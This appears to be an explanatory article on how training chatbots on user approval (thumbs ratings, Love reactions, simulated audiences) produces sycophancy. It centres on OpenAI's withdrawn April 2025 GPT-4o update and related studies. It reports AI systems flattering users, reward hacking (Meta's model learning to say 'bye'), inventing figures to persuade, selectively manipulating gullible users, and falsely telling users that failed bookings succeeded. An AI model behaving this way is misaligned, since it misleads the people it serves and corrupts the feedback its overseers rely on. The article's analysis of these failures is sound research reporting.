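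## ChatGPT in 2025: thumbs-up ratings as a training signal

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had started to flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI then published two explanations, and reporters later interviewed dozens of its employees, so the evidence about what happened is unusually good.

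### The update and its withdrawal

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. More worryingly, its replies also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

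Late on Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday, it began returning all users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The earlier version was also too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a late-March update known inside the company as GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than previous versions.

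### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the same week as the rollback. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and it promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help if people grow tired of flattery, but it would do less for someone who never finds out that the praise was undeserved, such as a user who spends months on a hopeless business plan and remains grateful for the encouragement.

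OpenAI gave a more technical explanation on 2 May. It trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new reward can weaken the influence of an old one without changing the old one itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks about a poor business plan. The primary reward gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering answer 6, while the thumbs reward gives the candid answer 5 and the flattering answer 9. Suppose OpenAI adds 0.3 times the thumbs reward to the total, and another change to the training happens to give flattering answers 1 extra point.

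| Training | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| With the thumbs reward | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| With the other change | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| With both | 9.5 | 9.7 |

The candid answer stays ahead if only one of the changes is made, so a developer who tested them separately would approve both. Together they put the flattering answer first, and training would then make flattering answers more common.

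OpenAI thinks something like this happened. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of users and the freshness of its data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally does. OpenAI called this an early assessment. Its account includes no experiment that removes only the thumbs reward, so the size of that reward's contribution is unknown.

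Press accounts differ on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the update's system prompt, which included the instruction to "match the user's vibe". If he was right, some of the flattery may have come from that instruction instead of the training.

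OpenAI still considers the thumbs signal useful in many cases, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This is plausible even after the April update, since someone who receives broken code or an obviously wrong date has good reason to press thumbs-down.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which are sets of test prompts on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The April update did well on them, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models already discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI also had safety evaluations that could block a release, but these mostly concerned misuse by malicious users.

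The update won its A/B test. OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested them on some users. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred the answers of the winning version, named HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

This test was poorly suited to finding the problem. It used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it partly repeated the measure OpenAI had just trained the model on. A flattering version would have lost only if the users in the test disliked flattery. The result on return visits also counts against OpenAI's plan to rely on longer-term satisfaction, because HH did well on that kind of measure too, at least during the test.

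OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, an exercise it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the update felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told The New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In both accounts, managers then chose good numbers over a few people's impressions, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

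It is less clear why the public complained about a model that test users had liked. One possible reason is that people rate one answer at a time, and a single compliment is pleasant. Once users compared screenshots, they could see that ChatGPT was praising everyone. The complaints may also have come from a vocal minority, while most users still liked the new version.

### How far OpenAI relied on user preferences

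OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on user preferences well before April 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025; reposted on Low's blog, 2025, under the title *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). People who had worked on the training told the Journal that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which one they preferred. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

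Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these signals improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning, the same sources said. But one version did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously on LM Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose, an increase that one person who worked on the model described as "like a 'wow' bump".

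This is the most direct report of how user preferences affected ChatGPT's abilities, though the sources were anonymous and the Journal gave no scores. The lack of improvement in science also doesn't mean that answers became less accurate, and people may have had good reasons to prefer the new ones, such as clearer emails. But if users had mainly been rewarding correct answers, ChatGPT would likely have improved somewhat on the science and reasoning tests.

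Some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. One told the Journal that OpenAI was training a model to copy users' preferences, and that you could then "stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". This is optimisation against a reward model, which carries the risks described earlier.

The commercial reasons to keep using the signals grew stronger in 2025. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily active users 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

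On Monday, 1 December, Altman sent a "code red" memo that delayed other products so that staff could improve ChatGPT, AP reported. According to the Journal article that Low reposted, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and gave as an example that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann took this to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even at the cost of more sycophancy, which is a stronger claim than the quoted words support. The Journal reported that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the method and could now benefit from it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

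### What has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B test results are good. It would offer some new versions first to volunteers who want to give detailed feedback. The company later told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not influence future models too strongly.

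Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o and more willing to challenge delusional beliefs. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting signs of mental illness, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Many users disliked the change and found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI considered that some people preferred GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let users choose a tone such as "friendly". Such a setting could satisfy people who want warmth without rewarding the model for agreeing with them, but only if it changes the wording of answers and not their content.

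OpenAI has also used feedback to choose what to test. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the company collected difficult conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. By OpenAI's own figures, its new GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in them. The complaints were used only to identify conversations worth checking, so they did not reward the model for pleasing users. Such a test would still miss errors that no user noticed.

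Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured sycophancy in a more recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. They ran it without special instructions and with three sets of instructions, one that put accuracy before agreement, one that encouraged mild sycophancy and one that encouraged strong sycophancy. The table shows three of their measures, in percent. Accuracy under pressure is the model's accuracy when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The last column shows how often the model told both people in a personal conflict that they were not at fault, after reading each person's side in a separate conversation.

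| Instructions | General knowledge | Accuracy under pressure | Supported both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 53.0 | 81.9 | 19.4 |
| None | 54.3 | 59.6 | 24.6 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6 | 44.7 | 40.7 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6 | 8.7 | 62.7 |

Scores on the general knowledge test hardly changed, because its questions gave no hint of what the user believed. Without an instruction to put accuracy first, the model's accuracy fell from 81.9% to 59.6% under pressure. The model could therefore defend many more correct answers than it did by default. Without special instructions, it also agreed with users' stated opinions 72–80% of the time on three question sets where 50% would be neutral.

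These results show that sycophancy persists in at least one newer model, but not whether it has decreased. Naveed and Fain didn't run the same tests on GPT-4o, and a small model in a researcher's chat window may behave differently from the full ChatGPT product.

### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

OpenAI could have avoided the April release with better tests, but the preference that misled it is not unique to ChatGPT's users. The strongest evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total.

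In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose four disputes in which the forum blamed the writer but GPT-4o did not. Each participant read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum.

In the other experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable (the sycophantic version) or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the sycophantic version than with the other.

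| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

People gave higher ratings to the sycophantic chatbot, which made them surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. They also described it as "objective" and "fair" about as often as people described the other chatbot that way. Making the replies friendlier or more machine-like in style did not change how people judged their own behaviour in the dispute.

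The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery in ordinary use. In the live conversations, the other chatbot treated participants as being in the wrong, and some may have disliked being blamed unfairly. Nobody checked who was at fault in those real conflicts. The imagined disputes are better evidence on accuracy because they had an outside verdict, though it came from a Reddit forum.

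Cheng and colleagues also showed that the problem extended beyond OpenAI. They tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 2,000 Reddit disputes in which the forum had blamed the writer. On average, the models produced answers clearing the writer in 51% of cases. The version of GPT-4o they used dated from November 2024, months before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

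Naveed and Fain made a fairer comparison by including a model with no special instructions. They assigned each of 200 people to one of four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the model without special instructions. The accuracy-first version also scored lowest for respect, although it was instructed to be respectful.

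The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the model without instructions. A company might therefore lose approval by making its assistant less sycophantic, but gain little by making it more so. The experiment had only about 50 people per version, too few to detect the small differences that a company can measure across many users. This may be why its result seems at odds with HH's success in OpenAI's A/B test.

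The policy questions had no correct answers, so participants never had to choose between a true answer and a pleasing one. The experiment also could not separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of the way the model expressed it. A warmer assistant might be able to contradict people without losing their approval, but the experiment didn't test one.

In a second experiment, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written. The accuracy-first version led people to add about 15 words to their drafts, compared with about 7 for the mildly sycophantic one. But an automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, so flattering feedback may do little harm on a simple task.

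Preferences also varied between people. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say it had understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice had given the most useful advice, and less likely than those who preferred the challenging chatbot to say their choice had given the most objective advice.

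The question a company asks therefore matters. "Which do you prefer?" invites people to reward the chatbot they enjoyed talking to, while "Which was more objective?" might produce a different winner. People can also recognise sycophancy when asked about it, though a thumbs-up button doesn't collect that judgement. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones on a sycophancy questionnaire, a very large difference.

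Some users trust ChatGPT less when they notice its flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. In about 1.29% of them, people said it had damaged their trust, since they can learn nothing from the praise of a chatbot that approves of everything. Others welcomed the validation, and some used ChatGPT as a kind of therapist.

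### Anthropic's analysis of thumbs ratings

Experiments with recruited participants can't show how people rate an assistant when they have real problems to solve. For this, the best evidence comes from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could weaken a user's own judgement, in three ways:

- Reality distortion: the user may come away with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms that someone is persecuting them.
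- Value judgement distortion: the user lets Claude decide moral questions, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion: the user hands over a personal decision or act, such as by sending a message to an ex-partner that Claude wrote word for word.

The most common severe form, potential reality distortion, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations. To see how people rated such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model classified each one.

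Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it cannot be explained simply by people who ask about relationships rating more generously than people who ask about code.

Among conversations in which harm seemed to have actually happened, ratings fell well below average when users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgements against their own values. Many of these users had expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Ratings stayed above average, however, when users had adopted false beliefs.

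This difference fits what OpenAI said about the thumbs-down. People mark an answer down when they discover it has hurt them. Someone who sends a disastrous message may find out within the hour, but someone who has accepted a false belief sees no reason to complain.

The ratings can't show that the distortions caused the approval, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The classifier made mistakes, and users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, but a company has little reason to exaggerate a finding that reflects badly on its product.

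Sharma and colleagues also found that potentially harmful conversations became more common among rated conversations during 2025, but they could not identify the cause. One possibility is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people press thumbs-down over broken code and personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. If so, thumbs data may become a poorer guide to accuracy as an assistant improves.

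Finally, the researchers tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on to an assistant. They used one Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, instead of one trained only on thumbs ratings. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, then applied best-of-n sampling to replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with n up to 32. If the reward model had scored harmful replies higher, it would have selected them more often as n grew.

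The share of harmful replies did not change substantially. The broader training seems to have kept the reward model from learning the strong preference for such replies that the raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't teach the model to reject them consistently. The prompts were artificial, and the labelling model sometimes labelled very similar replies differently, so a real effect in either direction could be hard to see. The researchers suggest training reward models to assess how an answer affects the user's own judgement, which a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation does not record.

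## Training on approval: Love reactions and simulated audiences

OpenAI's explanations of the GPT-4o update do not separate the effect of users' ratings from the effects of its other changes, but Meta has published a test that isolates the effect of user approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of the company's chatbot, Meta AI, that differed only in how much weight they gave to one kind of user approval, and compared them on real users.

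### How Meta trained on Love reactions

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to add a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They do this for about one reply in 1,000. The researchers chose this signal partly because it correlates with return visits. When the share of replies that a new user marked with a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that earning more hearts brings people back, because people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often.

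The training had four steps:

1. Collect examples. The researchers gathered a million replies, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They included extra replies with a Love reaction, so that these made up 10% of the examples.
2. Train a reward model. A small Llama 3 model learned to predict the probability of a Love reaction. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that had not, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time.
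3. Check the predictions. The researchers scored ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions that Meta had seen when it tested those versions on users.
4. Train the chatbot. A larger Llama 3 model learned from the best-scoring of its four answers to each prompt, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

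The fourth step used separate scores for helpfulness, safety and Love. The first two came from reward models trained on the choices of expert annotators. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while Love had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each score had its own set of prompts, so the system scored answers to the Love prompts only for Love.

The Love model predicted approval well but was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

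### What the A/B test found

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Love reactions are rare, so the 28% increase means about 1,280 per million prompts instead of 1,000. The result for the middle version is much less certain. Its 95% range is about 7 to 187 extra Love reactions per million prompts, and even this is too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many.

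Han and colleagues report a 4% or 16% loss of helpfulness, but a percentage of a reward score means little because the zero point is arbitrary. The difference between two scores is easier to interpret because the helpfulness model uses the Bradley–Terry formula described earlier. If the scores are on their original scale, a difference of 1.53 − 1.28 = 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version to the one with the 16% loss about 56% of the time. They would prefer the original to the middle version about 52% of the time.

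Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. The extra Love reactions suggest that people liked the chatbot's manner, but the A/B test did not measure whether its answers were more accurate.

### Why the chatbot said goodbye

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The reward model learned this pattern, and the chatbot then learned to say goodbye.

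When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, the version with the highest Love weight said goodbye in every reply. The researchers saw no such repetition in the middle version, but both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Lowering the weight therefore removed the repeated goodbyes but not the tendency to close conversations.

The word "bye" explains little of the increase in hearts. The share of replies containing it rose by about 2.1 percentage points, or 21,000 replies per million. If these extra replies were each twice as likely as average to receive a heart, they would add about 21 hearts per million replies, out of an increase of 280. Most of the increase must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone or farewells without the word.

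Ending conversations early could also raise the measured rate without producing more hearts. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain ten prompts each and receive ten hearts in total, a rate of 0.1% per prompt. If the chatbot ends each conversation after eight prompts and still gets ten hearts, the rate rises to 0.125%, an increase of 25%. Meta reported hearts per prompt, so its result does not rule this out. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a similar problem in A/B tests of chatbots generally. A model's replies affect what users ask next, so a new version can score better by steering people towards easier requests.

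### A weighted sum compared with a constraint

Han and colleagues suggest a repair, which they did not test: count the Love score only when the helpfulness score is high. An invented example shows how this differs from a weighted sum. It simplifies Meta's method by giving every reply both scores, from 0 to 10, and leaving out safety. A user asks whether WD-40 helps arthritis, and the model drafts three replies:

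- Plain: a full explanation of why it does not.
- Warm: the same answer with less detail and some sympathy.
- Goodbye: a quick "no", followed by good wishes and a loving farewell.

The weighted sum is 0.7 × helpfulness + Love weight × Love. In the last column, Love counts only if helpfulness is at least 6.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Love | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 | Love weight 0.3, with the constraint |
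|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | 2 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Warm | 7 | 5 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Goodbye | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

With a Love weight of 0.3, the goodbye wins, because in a weighted sum enough Love can make up for a loss of helpfulness. The constraint rules out the goodbye however much Love it gets, so the warm reply wins. A low Love weight also keeps the goodbye from winning, but then the warm reply doesn't win either.

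The constraint protects only what the helpfulness score measures. Suppose a fourth reply sympathetically claims that WD-40 eases stiff joints. If the helpfulness model doesn't detect the error and gives the reply a 7, and its Love score is 9, the reply meets the constraint and wins with 4.9 + 2.7 = 7.6. To exclude it, the developer would need a second constraint based on a separate accuracy check.

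Another team at Meta relied less on users' reactions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 generations of a model for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried five signals, including Love reactions, but kept only thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. The second signal counts against replies that end a conversation needlessly. They used both signals only to select training examples, and took their main reward from trained annotators because user signals remained noisy even after filtering.

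Seven of the eight models that Meta released this way raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. This suggests that a company can improve engagement without training directly on hearts. But the team's goal was engagement, for a product built around entertainment and social connection, so the result provides little evidence about accuracy.

Clicks can reward false details more directly. *PushGen* (2025), which describes a system that writes push notifications for videos, reports that people click more when a notification mentions a celebrity or a specific number. The system's developers avoided reinforcement learning on clicks because it could lead the model to invent such details.

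### Models trained to win over simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for approval makes models less truthful. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: writing a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

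The model wrote two versions for each source. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 different people, who each commented on the two versions and chose one. Some of these people were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou used two training methods:

- Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to write like the version that most of the audience chose, and discards the other.
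- Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict the audience's comments.

GPT-4o checked the posts and speeches for false claims by looking for numbers or statistics that were not in the source. For example, an article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model's post gave the toll as 80. GPT-4o checked the sales pitches for unfair or deceptive selling.

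The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model to the untrained one, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
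| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The best-known result, in the fifth row, is that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The gain refers to a win rate of 57.5%, which is 7.5 points above 50%. Disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024.

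Llama's posts also became more popular, but the number with invented figures fell from about 80 to 57. Even after training, Qwen invented figures less often than Llama did. Across the two models, the share of posts flagged rose from 4.72% to 5.16%, a relative increase of only 9%.

The size of Qwen's increase is also uncertain. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. This time, the flagged share for Qwen rose from 2.70% to 4.79% with text feedback, but fell slightly with rejection fine-tuning. The untrained model had not learned from either audience, so the difference between its two starting rates, 1.66% and 2.70%, is probably due to chance. The increase would be about 120% instead of 188.6% if it were measured from the average of those two rates, 2.18%.

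The evidence is more consistent for other kinds of harm. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language became more common with both audiences and both training methods, though the increases were often small. In the first experiment, the share of Qwen's speeches with populist language rose from 26.7% to 29.9% with text feedback. Some of the paper's headline figures combine results from different training runs. The paper pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

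Checking for new numbers is a narrow test of truth. A figure missing from the article may still be correct, and a post that blames the wrong group for a bombing would pass if it added no number. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 social media posts, but 20 posts are too few to estimate how many invented figures GPT-4o missed.

### How well simulated audiences predict real ones

El and Zou tested one of their trained models on people. Thirty-eight participants compared sales pitches written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. But the experiment covered only sales and didn't measure whether people noticed false claims. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to reject some invented claims, which would weaken the incentive to make them.

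Simulated audiences can predict clicks poorly. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used old A/B tests of headlines from the website Upworthy. They gave Qwen3-8B pairs of headlines with a clear winner and asked which one readers would click more. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, reached 72.1%. Training Qwen3-8B on clicks from earlier tests raised its accuracy to 86.5%.

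Without this training, Qwen favoured headlines phrased as questions, which real readers clicked less often. A model trained to please such a simulated audience could therefore learn to write headlines that fewer people click.

Simulating changes of opinion is also difficult. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), every model tested failed to reproduce participants' initial opinions. When the models weren't given those opinions, the changes they predicted also differed significantly from the real ones. This is a particular problem for the election task, where the reader's existing views should affect which speech wins.

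### Learning which users are easiest to win over

Unlike a social media post to a general audience, a chatbot can give each person a different answer. An earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), shows why this matters even if only 2% of users reward harmful advice.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a harmful plan, and 20 of them are easily won over. Careful advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of the other 980 users and 10% of the 20, for a total of 784 + 2 = 786. Encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 20% of the 980 and 90% of the 20, or 196 + 18 = 214. A chatbot that had to treat everyone alike would therefore get more thumbs-ups by giving careful advice. But one that can recognise the 20 users and encourages only them gets 784 + 18 = 802, which a developer who saw only the total would count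 as an improvement.

Williams and colleagues found this behaviour in a simulated therapy chat. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, 2% of whom rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while responding appropriately to the rest. It distinguished them using background information in the conversation, even when this information did not describe them as gullible.

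Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on such tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In a flight-booking task, however, the model trained on the filtered data stopped falsely telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, but manipulated them in another way, by discouraging them from booking. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

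The researchers set up the simulated users to give harmful feedback. The study therefore shows what can happen when a model is trained on such feedback, but it doesn't measure how many real people give it. Anthropic found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs, which makes it more plausible that some real people give such feedback.

### Penalising false claims during training

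Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a clearer rise in false claims than El and Zou did. Their experiment, reported in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of trials at London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. One language model played the prosecutor and another the juror. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so an invented fact was easier to identify than in an open-ended sales pitch.

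The prosecutor made three arguments and was rewarded according to how much they raised the juror's stated probability of convicting. Against a stubborn juror who started at 10%, training raised the final probability from 59% to 96% for the smaller of two Qwen models, and from 47% to 96% for the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Logical arguments were also associated with larger increases, but the reward did not distinguish them from inventions. The trained models also became worse at recognising claims they had made up, so some of the inventions may have been errors rather than deliberate lies.

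Telling the models which tactics to avoid helped a little at first, but the effect faded during training. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misleading or coercive tactic they used worked better, cutting the number of such tactics by 55–57%, and by 61–72% when the models had first learned from honest arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini. With the penalty, however, the models' persuasiveness improved less.

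This penalty is another weighted sum, so it has the same weakness as the Love score. A tactic that raises the juror's probability by more than 0.3 is still worth using. The penalty also counted each type of tactic only once per case, so a second invented fact added no further penalty. This may help explain why misleading tactics fell less than coercive ones.

Wei and colleagues also trained the models to identify invented claims. The models became almost perfect at this, but used misleading and coercive tactics about as often as before.
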